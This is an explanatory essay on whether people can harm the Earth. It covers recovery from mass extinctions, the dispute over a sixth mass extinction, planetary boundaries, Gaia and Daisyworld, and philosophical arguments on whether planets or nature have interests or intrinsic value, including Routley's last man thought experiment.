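Land animals did not recover much faster. The data in *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction* show no recovery in the number of genera of four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants until the Middle Triassic, if then.

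These dates differ partly because an ecosystem can keep nearly all its ways of life while losing most of its species. Burrowers, grazers and predators may all survive, but with only a few species in each role. Palaeontologists call these survivors a "skeleton crew". Such an ecosystem still works, but the loss of one more species may leave a role empty.

The old species did not return in any of these cases. Trilobites had lived in the sea for about 270 million years and left no descendants. The large predators of the Triassic seas included marine reptiles unlike anything in the Permian. Evolution starts from the survivors, and a lost species could evolve again only if the same long series of mutations and circumstances recurred. Nicholls and colleagues discuss whether "restructuring" would be a better word than "recovery".

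Counting species can also make a loss look easier to repair than it is. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, give the example of the tuatara, the only surviving species of a reptile order with more than 250 million years of evolutionary history. If it died out, a new species of lizard would restore the number of reptile species but not that history. Mammals have lost five families since 1500, and new species of mouse could restore the number of mammal species long before anything as distinctive as those families evolved.

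### Is a sixth mass extinction under way?

Biologists compare today's extinction rate with the background rate, the rate in ordinary times, to tell whether it is unusual. Marshall and colleagues put the median lifespan of a species at about two million years, which means half of all species die out within that time. At that rate, a group of one million species should lose roughly one every three years, or about 170 over five centuries.

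The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main global register of threatened and extinct species. It has assessed about 163,000 species, and Wiens and Saban count 989 recent extinctions in its data. At the background rate, we would expect about 28 extinctions among the assessed species, so the actual number is about 35 times as high. Among the roughly two million species that biologists have named, we would expect about 350, so the same 989 extinctions are less than three times the expected number. This second comparison assumes that none of the unassessed species has gone extinct.

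Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, argue that the Red List misses most extinctions because it covers nearly all birds and mammals but only a tiny fraction of invertebrates. They studied molluscs, especially land snails, and by "extrapolating boldly" estimated that 150,000 to 260,000 species, or 7.5 to 13% of all known species, may have died out since about 1500. That is more than 400 times the background figure. Their estimate depends on how well molluscs represent other groups, and many of the molluscs known to be extinct lived on islands, where extinction has been far more common. Published estimates vary even more widely, and *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, a 2026 preprint, gives current rates from 20 to 8,343 times background.

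In February 2025, Wiens and Saban published an opinion piece that accepted a serious biodiversity crisis but questioned whether it is a mass extinction. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine replied that the piece had understated losses by dividing known extinctions by all identified species. Cowie told the Arizona Daily Star (2025) that about 300 of the roughly 6,000 mollusc species biologists have evaluated, or 5%, are extinct, and that nobody knows how many of the tens of thousands of others are. Wiens and Saban responded in August with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

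Their September study does use assessed groups as the denominator. It found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45% of those with at least one assessed species. About three-quarters of them lived only on islands, where invasive species were the main cause of extinction, and losses peaked around 1900. Wiens and Saban therefore think that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones on the mainland, where habitat loss matters more. This is a good reason not to extend the old trend in a straight line, but it doesn't show that future losses will be small. Counting genera also understates the loss of species, as it does in the fossil record. Moreover, assessors have covered only 3% of arthropod genera.

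Wiens and Saban were challenging a 2023 study by Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who responded in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* (2025). Ceballos thought the disagreement was largely semantic. Both argued that collapsing populations matter more than whether a species' last individual is still alive. Mongabay's *A slowdown not salvation* (2025) reports that ecosystems are losing abundance even as outright extinctions slow. For a sentientist or a biocentrist, population losses are a more direct measure of damage than extinctions.

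The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Cowie and colleagues accept that, by the 75% definition, a sixth mass extinction has not yet happened. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still destroy 30 or 40% of all species within a century. Marshall and colleagues think today's rate of loss may be the second fastest in half a billion years, behind only the end-Cretaceous extinction, although the total loss so far is small. They suggest calling it an "incipient Anthropocene mass extinction".

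If four of the Big Five mass extinctions did not reach the 75% threshold, the threshold also matters less than the argument about it implies. According to the 2026 preprint, losing three-quarters of species at modern rates would take between about 2,600 and 34,800 years. That loss would seem gradual to anyone living through it but look very abrupt in the fossil record.

### The Earth system and the planetary boundaries

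People can change the state of the Earth system more easily than they can stop the processes that maintain it. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of past hot periods, finds that the present warming is about ten times as fast as a natural warming around 56 million years ago, and too fast for most land species to adapt. According to *Don't Forget the Past!*, greenhouse gas emissions will delay the next ice age by tens of thousands of years. Weathering will eventually remove the extra carbon dioxide, but on a timescale of half a million years, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. The Earth will almost certainly remain habitable in some form, but its present state is in danger.

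Planetary boundaries estimate how far people can safely push that state. The Earth system scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change and ocean acidification. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), researchers track each process with one or two measurable quantities. Conditions are safe below the boundary, increasingly risky above it, and high-risk beyond a second line.

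People had crossed three boundaries by 2009, four by 2015 and six by 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. The count reached seven in 2025 and was still seven in PIK and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026).

The planetary boundaries mark a safe operating space for humanity, and life has often flourished outside it. Carbon dioxide was far above today's level in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago, and Edge's essayist Morton called it "not such a terrible place". But there were no farms or coastal cities then. Crossing seven of the nine boundaries raises the risk of large, abrupt or irreversible changes to the conditions in which people have built their societies. It does not mean that the planet is seven-ninths of the way to being dead or that human extinction is close, and how dangerous those changes would be to humanity is a separate question.

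The table gives a rough judgement for each sense of "the planet", leaving aside technologies with no natural precedent.

| Sense of "the planet" | Worst plausible human damage | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical body | Marks on the surface | None needed |
| Any life at all | Heavy losses, but microbes and probably much else survive | None needed for life to continue |
| Earth system | A much hotter state with more acidic oceans | Tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of years |
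| Present species and ecosystems | A third or more of species within a century or so, and perhaps three-quarters over thousands of years | Roughly 5 to 15 million years for diversity and ecosystem structure, possibly longer; never for the lost species |
| Individual organisms | Early death or loss of habitat for a large share of wild plants and animals | Years to centuries for populations that survive; never for the individuals that die |
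| Conditions people need | Loss of a stable climate and of many of the ecosystems people rely on | Up to hundreds of thousands of years for the climate, and millions for ecosystems |

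## Whether a planet can be harmed or have interests

People can damage the Earth system and wipe out many of its species, but damage to a thing, such as a scratch on a car, is not always bad for that thing. If the Earth, like a car, has no interests, damaging it is wrong only because of the effects on people and other organisms, or because the Earth has some other kind of value. If the Earth does have interests, as the car's owner does, people could wrong the planet itself.

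### Interests and life

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974) argued that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or could have, interests. His first reason was that someone must be able to represent a right holder, and a representative needs interests to speak for. His second was that a right holder must be able to benefit, which requires a good of its own. The Taj Mahal has no such good, and its custodians look after it for the sake of a nation's pride or of art lovers, not for its own welfare. Feinberg was writing about rights, but his second reason also applies to anything else people might owe to a thing for its own sake, because acting for a thing's sake means acting for its good, and a thing without interests has no good of its own.

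Feinberg thought that interests come from desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs, so dogs have interests but trees do not. A tree needs water only in the way a car needs oil, and running out of oil is not a misfortune for the car. He also denied that species have interests: "Individual elephants can have interests, but the species elephant cannot." He thought we have duties to protect threatened species, but that we owe those duties to future human beings.

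The Earth has no beliefs or desires, so it also fails Feinberg's test for having interests. He accepted that states and companies have rights, but his explanation does not extend to the Earth. He explained a state's rights as the rights of the people who act for it under a constitution, and its interests as those of its members. The Earth has no constitution, and its members are the people and animals whose interests he had already counted.

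Plants are the weak point in Feinberg's argument. He explained that the Taj Mahal has no interests because mere things lack wishes and hopes, as well as "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". Trees have the last three, and he excluded them only by adding the requirement that anything with interests must have beliefs.

The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster replied in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978) that being alive is enough to have interests. McShane (2014) explains in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* that, on this reasoning, pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals find what keeps them alive and avoid what threatens them. An amoeba uses chemical signals for the same purpose. Goodpaster therefore thought that feeling is "ancillary to something more important", and he quoted a comparison of pleasure to the applause for a job well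 done. If staying alive is what matters, organisms that do so without feeling anything also have interests.

This explains why feelings evolved, but a thing's origin doesn't settle what matters about it. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped children survive and reproduce, yet a parent can reasonably care more about the love than about the number of grandchildren. In *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Dussault (2018) discusses a related challenge from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who ties welfare to a subject's own point of view. Sumner thinks an oak can be a fine specimen without anything being good *for* it.

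Goodpaster's test is still the broader of the two, and the Earth would pass if it were alive. Goodpaster took this possibility seriously. He cited early work on the Gaia hypothesis and asked why moral concern should stop at things the size of ordinary organisms.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

The British chemist James Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis after working for NASA in the 1960s on how to detect life on Mars. The Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so they must be constantly replenished, mostly by living organisms. The air of Mars is close to chemical equilibrium, which suggested to Lovelock that Mars is dead. In the 1970s he and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed that organisms also keep the Earth's surface suitable for life. They pointed out that the Sun has brightened by roughly 40% since the Earth formed, but the oceans have neither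 boiled away nor stayed frozen.

Critics asked how organisms could regulate a planet without planning to. Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a mathematical model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies reflect 25% of the light that falls on them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%, so black patches are warmer than white ones. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing below about 5°C or above about 40°C. The planet's star slowly brightens, and the following happens:

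1. While the star is dim, only black daisies are warm enough to grow.
2. As they spread, the planet absorbs more light and warms up, which lets white daisies grow too.
3. As the star brightens further, black daisies begin to overheat and white ones replace them. The planet now reflects more light, which keeps it cool.
4. Eventually white daisies cover as much ground as they can. More sunlight then heats the planet until they die, and the temperature jumps.

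This effect is strong enough to hold each kind of daisy at a constant temperature while both survive. Daisies in a patch at temperature *T* grow at the rate β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)². The area a kind covers is steady when *x*β = γ, where *x* is the share of ground that is bare and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3. Both kinds have the same *x* and γ, so they can coexist only if they also have the same β. Since the growth curve is symmetrical, the black patches must then be as far above 22.5°C as the white ones are below it. The model makes black patches 10 degrees warmer than white ones, so black patches stay at 27.5°C and white ones at 17.5°C, and a change in the star's brightness alters only the areas they cover.

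| Star's brightness (1 = standard) | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 5°C | 26°C | 67% of ground | Almost none |
| 1.00 | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.36 | 51°C | 19°C | Almost none | 67% |

Daisyworld answers the objection that regulation requires foresight, because no daisy acts for the planet's sake. But the Earth may not work this way. In the model, the warmth that helps a black daisy also helps a cold planet, but real organisms can prosper by making conditions worse for others. When bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, they probably poisoned many of the microbes then alive. The result also depends on the daisies' preferred temperatures staying fixed. When David Robertson and Joseph Robinson let these temperatures evolve in "Darwinian Daisyworld" (1998), regulation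 broke down because the daisies adapted to the heat instead of counteracting it. Lovelock and Timothy Lenton replied that real organisms can adapt only so far, and that regulation returns once the model includes such limits.

The weathering of silicate rock is the main process that regulates the Earth's climate over the long term. Plants and microbes speed it up, but it would work to some extent on a planet without life. So it is unclear how much of the climate's self-regulation comes from life.

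### Can a single planet evolve?

Bodies regulate their temperature because natural selection favoured ancestors that did it well. The biologist Richard Dawkins argued that the Earth cannot have acquired self-regulation in this way, because that would require a population of competing planets that reproduce.

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle had raised similar doubts in 1981 but later found a possible answer to them. In "Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia" (2014), he argued that selection can work without competition or reproduction, as long as some things last longer than others. Suppose that 1,000 planets have life and half of them have a feedback that stabilises the climate. Life has a 90% chance of surviving each billion years on a planet with the feedback and a 50% chance on a planet without it. After three billion years, about 365 of the first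 group and 63 of the second would still have life. Of the planets that still had life, 85% would have the feedback, up from 50% at the start, although no planet had competed or reproduced. A biosphere that lasts longer also has more time to gain other features that help it last.

Doolittle's argument matters here because many biocentrists base interests on natural selection. McShane explains that they usually rely on the philosopher Larry Wright's account of functions. On this account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to leave descendants. An organism's interests then consist in its traits doing what evolution selected them to do. If the Earth has stabilising feedbacks because they kept its life going, perhaps it has interests too.

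But survival alone does not seem enough to give something interests. Waves wear down soft stones faster than hard ones, so most of the pebbles on an old beach are hard. If helping pebbles survive gave hardness a function, a pebble would have an interest in staying hard. Doolittle can reply that a biosphere, unlike a pebble, keeps acquiring new features. That makes the biosphere more like something that evolves, but we would still need to know why acquiring features gives it a good of its own.

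### Goals and by-products

In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen argued that ecosystems do not have interests, and his argument applies even more directly to planets. He distinguished a system's goals from the by-products of what its parts do. The biologist George Williams had drawn a similar distinction using deer. Each deer runs fast because speed helped its ancestors escape predators, while the herd is fast only because it consists of fast deer. Cahen thought that goals, unlike by-products, can give rise to interests. He concluded that an ecosystem's stability is a by-product unless natural selection acts on whole communities, which most biologists doubted.

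In the Daisyworld model, daisies grow where they can, and their growth keeps the planet's temperature steady. Lovelock and Watson built the model to show that regulation needs no purpose, which also makes it easier to deny that a planet regulated this way has a purpose.

A tendency to return to the same state is not enough for a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is pursuing a goal, with a pendulum swinging back to rest, which is not. The Earth's climate returns to a mild temperature after a volcanic eruption, but that alone does not show that it has a goal, since the pendulum also returns to an earlier state. Sensors and controls would not clearly show this either, because a household thermostat has both. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, calls this the "Problem of Scope": if functional organisation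 is enough for interests, machines may have interests too.

McShane thinks arguments like Cahen's fail because they separate organisms too cleanly from ecological wholes. Biologists used to look for a single "unit of selection". They now distinguish between things that are copied, such as genes, things that interact directly with the environment, and things that show the resulting adaptations, so it is no longer obvious which of these should have interests. A human body also contains vast numbers of microbes and stretches of viral DNA, which makes it partly an ecological community. If a person can still have interests, then being a community cannot by itself prevent a forest from having them.

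She says this removes an obstacle to the interests of wholes but does not show that they have any. It may weaken biocentrism more than it supports ecocentrism. If selection does not clearly single out organisms, we could give interests to forests, or we could go back to Feinberg and require that anything with interests have a point of view. The Earth would still be a harder case than a forest, since there are many forests and some may do better than others because of how they are organised.

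### What would be good for the Earth?

Even if these objections fail and the Earth does have interests, we would still need to know what they are. Sandler and Crane (2006) raise the same problem about species in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*. They are replying to the philosopher Lawrence Johnson, who argued that a species is a living thing with interests beyond those of its members.

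Sandler and Crane accept that a species is a single thing with organisms as its parts, but a Styrofoam cup is also a single thing with parts. Johnson also claims that species are alive, because they take in energy and maintain themselves through feedback. Sandler and Crane reply that if the definition of life is loose enough to include species, we no longer have much reason to think that everything alive has interests. The Earth may fit Johnson's definition better than a species does, since it takes in sunlight, gives off heat and has real feedbacks, but the same reply applies to it.

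They then ask how to complete the sentence "Species X has an interest in _____". The most plausible answers are lasting a long time, having a large population and being able to adapt. Keeping its present traits can't be the answer, because a species often has to change to avoid extinction. The plausible answers have little to do with how well individuals live. For example, a wolf flourishes by running in a pack and avoiding injury, which are not things the species *Canis lupus* does.

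The sentence is even harder to complete for the Earth. It can't have an interest in its present climate or atmosphere simply because it has them now. Its air once contained almost no oxygen, and about 700 million years ago ice probably reached the tropics. If anything is good for the Earth, it is most plausibly having life for a long time, and perhaps having a lot of it. Jellyfish could replace whales without harming those interests, and nothing people are likely to do would affect how long life lasts. Adding coral reefs and a cool climate to the list would make it fit what environmentalists want to protect, but it is hard to see why these are good for the planet and not just for the creatures now living on it.

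Sandler and Crane add, following Taylor, that having interests is not enough for moral standing. We can know what is good for an oak and still ask whether we should care. So even if we agreed on what the Earth's interests are, that alone would not give us duties to the Earth.

### Callicott's Earth ethic

The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott spent decades defending Leopold's land ethic, the view that people should preserve biotic communities. He came to think that it cannot coherently be scaled up to a whole planet, and so cannot deal with climate change. He found an alternative in a 1923 essay in which Leopold urged respect for the whole Earth as a living being, anticipating the Gaia hypothesis.

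The land ethic starts from David Hume's idea that morality grows out of sympathy for members of one's community. Collomb explains in *J. Baird Callicott, Science, and the Unstable Foundation of Environmental Ethics* how Callicott extends this sympathy to other species, which evolution shows to be our distant relatives. The Earth ethic is closer to Kant, who based morality on respect for beings that are ends in themselves. It also relies on the science of biogeochemical cycles rather than the community ecology behind the land ethic.

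In *Thinking Like a Planet* (2013), Callicott argued that respect for the living Earth gives little practical guidance on climate change because, as Gould also thought, people cannot seriously harm the Earth. They can, however, ruin the mild climate in which civilisation developed. He therefore argued that an ethic for the planetary scale should be mainly about people: our children and grandchildren, whom we can love as individuals, and beyond them human civilisation as a whole. He kept the land ethic for forests, prairies and other communities that people can destroy.

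The conclusion that we cannot harm the Earth depends on what harm is. Someone who recovers fully from a beating was still harmed by it, so the Earth's survival does not show that we cannot harm it. To show that, we would have to know that pushing the Earth into a hotter state is not bad for it while that state lasts. Callicott can say this because he gives the planet no interest in its present state, but his argument then rests more on the planet's lack of detailed interests than on its toughness.

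Kantian respect also doesn't seem to depend on whether its object can be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral standing can give reasons to respect a being's autonomy as well as to promote its welfare. Reading a stranger's diary is wrong even if she never finds out and loses nothing. If the Earth deserves such respect, carelessly altering its climate might be disrespectful even if it did the Earth no harm. The difficulty is that someone who reads the diary ignores its owner's will, while the Earth has no will to ignore.

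A third problem is that climate change also affects forests and reefs. Callicott's land ethic says that these matter for their own sake, so it gives reasons to cut emissions that have nothing to do with people. It doesn't need to be scaled up to do this, since damage to a thousand local communities is still damage to local communities. His argument therefore supports an anthropocentric climate policy less than it first appears to.

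Callicott's use of scale is also questionable. Ecologists of the 1970s and 1980s increasingly saw fires, storms and other disturbances as normal, which made it hard to tell people to keep ecosystems stable. According to Collomb, Callicott rescued the land ethic by comparing the scale of human disturbances with that of natural ones. But by this test the present warming, which is far faster than the natural warming 56 million years ago, looks abnormal for the planet as well. Callicott would have to explain why abnormal disturbance is wrong in a forest but not a wrong to the Earth. Collomb worries more generally that an ethic built on science has to change when the science does. Such an ethic would soon have to give up respect for the Earth as a living being if the Gaia hypothesis turned out to be false.

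### Would it be wrong to level Mars?

So far the Earth's claim to moral standing has depended on its life. We can test whether a planet could matter as a physical body by considering one without life. Mars may have microbes underground, but suppose that it has none and never will, that scientists have recorded everything they could learn from it, and that nobody wants to visit. A bored billionaire then sends machines to grind down Olympus Mons, a volcano about two and a half times as high as Everest, and to fill in Valles Marineris, a canyon system some 4,000 kilometres long. Routley's last man argument similarly tests whether living nature matters by removing the people who might miss it.

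Feinberg's and Goodpaster's tests both imply that this does no wrong to Mars, but many people would still feel that something is amiss. Rolston defended that reaction in a 1986 essay, "The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System". He thought that natural processes can create things of value without life or observers, and that people should respect places striking enough to deserve a proper name. He also gave weight to places with extreme features, rich histories, beauty or the potential to create something new. Olympus Mons meets most of these criteria. On his view, Mars can have value as an achievement of nature without having interests or a welfare.

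A sceptic can accept that Olympus Mons is magnificent and explain this by how it affects people. We name things that stand out to creatures of our size and eyesight. A microbe would not notice the volcano, and a being the size of a galaxy would hardly notice Mars. It is also hard to say what Mars has lost. Impacts, lava and wind made its present landscape by destroying earlier ones, and an asteroid could flatten a mountain tomorrow without anyone thinking it had done something terrible. If the billionaire's machines leave a new plain with its own strange history, Rolston needs a reason to prefer the old landscape.

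The sceptic can also explain the feeling that something is wrong by pointing to the billionaire's character. Destroying something magnificent for no reason shows arrogance and a lack of appreciation, which are faults in a person whether or not the thing had value in itself. Rolston could answer that destruction shows a lack of appreciation only if there was something to appreciate. That is fair, but "something to appreciate" could mean beauty that exists only for observers. The example therefore doesn't settle whether Mars has value in itself, though it suggests that any such value is easy to outweigh.

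Few defenders of lifeless nature would disagree with that last point. *The terraforming of Mars as seen through the lens of biocentrism* (Freuding, 2023) concludes that ecocentrism would permit people to make Mars habitable if they had a strong enough reason and did it respectfully. The billionaire has no such reason, but people escaping a global disaster might.

Waldkoenig (2025), in *Nonlife, Ethics, and Earthly Relation*, objects to judging the moral standing of rocks by whether they share some feature with people. She favours an ethics of relationships, drawing on the philosopher Martin Buber and on Indigenous thinkers such as Vine Deloria Jr. In Indigenous ethics as she describes it, what people owe a place and its beings depends on their long-standing reciprocal relationships with them. This fits a mountain that a community has lived beside for centuries better than it fits Mars, where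 nobody has lived. Waldkoenig says she is offering only reasons to look for an ethics of lifeless things, so it is unclear what she would say about the billionaire.

If the kind of value Rolston describes exists, it matters on Earth too. It would count against blasting the top off a mountain to reach coal, even if no plant or animal lived there. It would add very little to the case against global warming, because warming leaves most mountains intact.

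### Rights of nature

Some legal systems recognize rights of nature. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature, or Pacha Mama (an Andean name for Mother Earth), the right to exist and to maintain its cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Anyone can ask the authorities to enforce these rights. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied on these rights to stop mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest.

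Bolivia's Law of the Rights of Mother Earth (2010) is closer to the Gaia hypothesis. It defines Mother Earth as a dynamic living system made up of all living systems and organisms, and lists its rights to life, diversity, water, clean air, balance, restoration and freedom from pollution. It also provides for an official defender of these rights.

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets human rights treaties for much of Latin America and the Caribbean, issued an advisory opinion on the climate emergency at the request of Chile and Colombia. By four votes to three, the judges endorsed recognising nature and its components as subjects of rights. They presented this recognition largely as a legal development that helps protect ecosystems in the long term.

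Nature can have legal rights without having interests in Feinberg's sense. Companies have legal rights, and nobody thinks that a company can feel pain or want anything apart from the people involved in it. A legal right needs rules about what it protects and who may go to court over it. The Earth has no charter or officials, but a legislature can supply both. Feinberg would presumably add that the officials really serve the interests of people, and perhaps of animals. The Inter-American Court's practical reasons are compatible with that reading.

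Some of these laws go further in their wording. Bolivia's law calls Mother Earth a living system, which is close to claiming that she passes Goodpaster's test. Ecuador's constitution protects nature's cycles and structure without saying that their loss would be bad for nature, but the word "respect", applied to nature's existence, suggests that nature's rights are more than a convenient way to bring lawsuits. Many supporters, especially in Indigenous movements, believe that Mother Earth is alive and that people owe her respect. The laws are good evidence that people hold this belief and that it has political influence, but passing them doesn't show that it is true.

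It would still be useful to a judge if a forest had interests. A child's guardian can ask what is good for the child, but a forest's guardian has to choose a standard. If a cloud forest is drying out as the climate warms, the guardian could ask for irrigation to keep the present trees alive, or let a drier kind of forest replace them. Ecuador's constitution protects both existing structure and evolutionary processes, so it could support either choice.

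One can also believe in duties to the Earth without believing that it has rights. Rolston (1993), in *Rights and Responsibilities on the Home Planet*, considers "rights" an awkward word in biology and prefers to say that people have responsibilities, including one to the planet itself. He gives people a right to "a natural environment with integrity", but says animals and plants have values that people should respect. This avoids the question of what would be claimed in court on the Earth's behalf, but it depends on nature having value that does not come from anyone's interests.

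## Whether nature has value in a world without people

If nature has value that doesn't come from anyone's interests, as Rolston believes, it should keep that value when nobody is left to benefit from it. Philosophers have tested this by imagining worlds without people and asking whether it matters what those worlds are like.

### Moore's two worlds

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing is good except in relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. He accepted that people call a landscape good because it is beautiful, but claimed that no one would think it rational to create natural beauty "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

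In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore thought it better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one, even if no person could ever experience either. He asked readers to imagine one world containing whatever they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets, all in perfect proportion, and another that is "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore still thought we should do what we could to produce the beautiful world rather than the other.

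G. E. Moore tested for intrinsic value by what he called the method of isolation, in which we imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. A thing alone in the universe can't be a means to anything else, so whatever value it has must be intrinsic.

Even in 1903 Moore thought that unseen beauty had very little value compared with someone's awareness of beauty. In *The Last Man*, Lamb (2018) describes how Moore later gave up the idea that unseen beauty had any value. By 1912 Moore thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience, which is close to Sidgwick's view.

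Moore's example is also more about beauty than about nature. A real heap of filth would be full of bacteria and fungi, and a biocentrist might prefer it to a range of snowy mountains with a few trees. Neither world contains any humans, but Moore filled the bad one with whatever is most disgusting "to us", so the comparison depends on human taste, which other animals might not share.

### The last man and the last people

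In 1973 the New Zealand philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the surname Sylvan, presented a similar case to the World Congress of Philosophy in Bulgaria. A man who has survived the collapse of the world system is the last person alive. He kills every living thing he can, animal or plant, though "painlessly if you like, as at the best abattoirs".

Routley was attacking a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people should be able to do what they wish as long as they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. Since "others" usually means other people, he called this principle "basic (human) chauvinism". The last man harms no other person and does himself no lasting injury, so the principle permits what he does, but Routley thought it was wrong.

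In a second case, radiation has made everyone infertile, and the many people still alive know they are the last generation. They humanely kill all the wild animals and fish, farm all the fertile land intensively, and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. They may have good reasons, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping everyone too busy to worry about extinction. Routley added this case because a defender of Western ethics could deal with the last man case by adding a rule against wilfully destroying natural resources. The last people do not destroy wilfully, but Routley thought they had still behaved badly, because they would leave the world an "ugly and largely wrecked place".

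Lamb puts the argument in a simple logical form:

1. If the freedom principle is true, the last man does nothing wrong.
2. The last man does something wrong.
3. So the freedom principle is false.

The argument is valid, but Lamb stresses how little it establishes. It tells us one thing that an adequate ethic must leave out and almost nothing about what to put in. Routley did not mention intrinsic value in 1973. He did so in 1980, in a longer paper with Val Routley, which also attacked the idea that things have value only if people use them, care about them or made them. To show that nature has intrinsic value, the argument needs two more steps:

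4. The best explanation of why the last man acts wrongly is that the living things he destroys have intrinsic value.
5. So those living things probably have intrinsic value.

Most critics have challenged step 4, and some have challenged step 2. Others doubt that Western ethics is as narrow as Routley thought. Callicott wrote in 1979 that he could not find a major European ethical system that passes Routley's test. But Attfield (2008) notes in *The Ethics of the Environment*, an anthology that reprints Routley's paper, that some who accept Routley's conclusion find the same idea in much older traditions, for example in Psalm 104. If they are right, we may not need a new ethic, but nature could still have the value Routley saw in it.

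Even the full argument leaves open how much nature matters. The last man gains at most a little amusement from the killing, so even a tiny amount of value in a forest would count against him. The last people get food and work from what they destroy, which makes their case a better test of how much the forest matters. People are also less likely to agree about that case, since someone who condemns the last man without hesitation may well forgive people who cleared a forest to feed themselves.

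The argument also would not show that trees have moral standing. Val Routley distinguished obligations *concerning* a thing from obligations *towards* it. She took the distinction from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who thought that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that this would not be a duty to the painting.

### Is he just a bad person?

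The American philosopher Hill (1983) begins *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* with a real case. A wealthy eccentric bought a house shaded by a huge old avocado tree, cut down everything that grew there and covered the yard with asphalt. He was within his rights as the owner, but Hill wondered what sort of person would do that.

Hill compares destroying nature to the act of a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother until he inherits her money, and then secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may harm no one and violate no rights, but it shows something bad about the grandson. Hill thinks that people who destroy nature may make us uneasy for a similar reason. They may lack humility, or be unwilling to accept that they are natural creatures themselves. He claims only that indifference to plants often goes with the absence of traits from which virtues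 grow, not that it is a vice in itself. A child who learns to care about a lost hamster or a favourite tree is learning that things can matter apart from their effects on her.

Hill also imagines a critic who loves hiking and photographing wildflowers but says that if all sentient beings were going to die tomorrow, "we might as well blow up all plant life as well". He replies that the critic enjoys the flowers without cherishing them, whereas people who take joy in something usually come to cherish it, as they do with mementos, and want it to survive for its own sake.

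Attfield reports a common objection to this approach, that something must make it wrong to behave like a vandal in the first place. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment: The last man on Earth* similarly compares Hill's reply to saying that bullying is wrong only because it makes you a bad person. The objection is strong but not decisive, because some acts reflect badly on a person even though their objects have no value. We would worry about a man who spent his evenings dismembering lifelike dolls, though nobody thinks the dolls matter for their own sake. But his behavior worries us because the dolls look like people, and it is less clear what a redwood represents if the tree itself doesn't matter.

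Hill's explanation works better for the last man, who seems to be killing things for fun, than for the last people, whose motives can be quite decent. Callicott's 1979 summary has them acting out of bitterness, which, as Lamb points out, spoils the example. Hill could say they too lack humility. But suppose they are modest and kind, love the forest, and regretfully cut it down for some small convenience because they believe only people matter. If we still think they are mistaken, their mistake is presumably about the forest.

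### Animals and painless killing

The last man kills animals as well as plants, so a sentientist can condemn him without valuing the plants themselves. Making the killing painless doesn't avoid this objection, because it still deprives a deer of the rest of its life, and few people think murder is acceptable if the victim feels nothing. The original case therefore shows at most that people are not the only beings that matter.

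The Routleys recognised the problem and said that an example would count against the ethics of animal liberation only if its wilderness had no sentient creatures. The blog post *The Last Man* (2010) nearly meets this condition. In it, only plants, microbes and invertebrates will outlive the last human being, who decides to destroy the last redwood "just for fun". Since some invertebrates may be able to feel, it would be safer to leave them out of the example too.

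Even if no animals were left, a sentientist could object to destroying all plants, because animals might evolve again and would need plants to eat. Land plants probably have more than a billion years left, which may be long enough for this to happen. To test whether plants matter for their own sake, we therefore have to assume that nothing able to feel will ever evolve again. That assumption is hard to keep in mind while picturing a forest.

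### Habits from ordinary life

In ordinary life, destroying a forest nearly always hurts someone, so we learn to condemn it. We may still feel that it is wrong when a philosopher describes a case with no victims, just as a visitor on the glass floor of a tall tower may be terrified while knowing that the glass will hold. Our feeling in that case may be no more evidence that the destruction is wrong than her fear is evidence that the floor is unsafe.

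If habit were the whole explanation, we would react most strongly when the last man destroys things that people usually need. Burning a warehouse full of banknotes, smashing every traffic light in Chicago and blowing up a power station would ordinarily be serious crimes. In his world they seem harmless, and most of us stop minding once we remember that nobody will need money or electricity again. Many people still mind about the redwood, so their reaction to it is probably more than a leftover habit.

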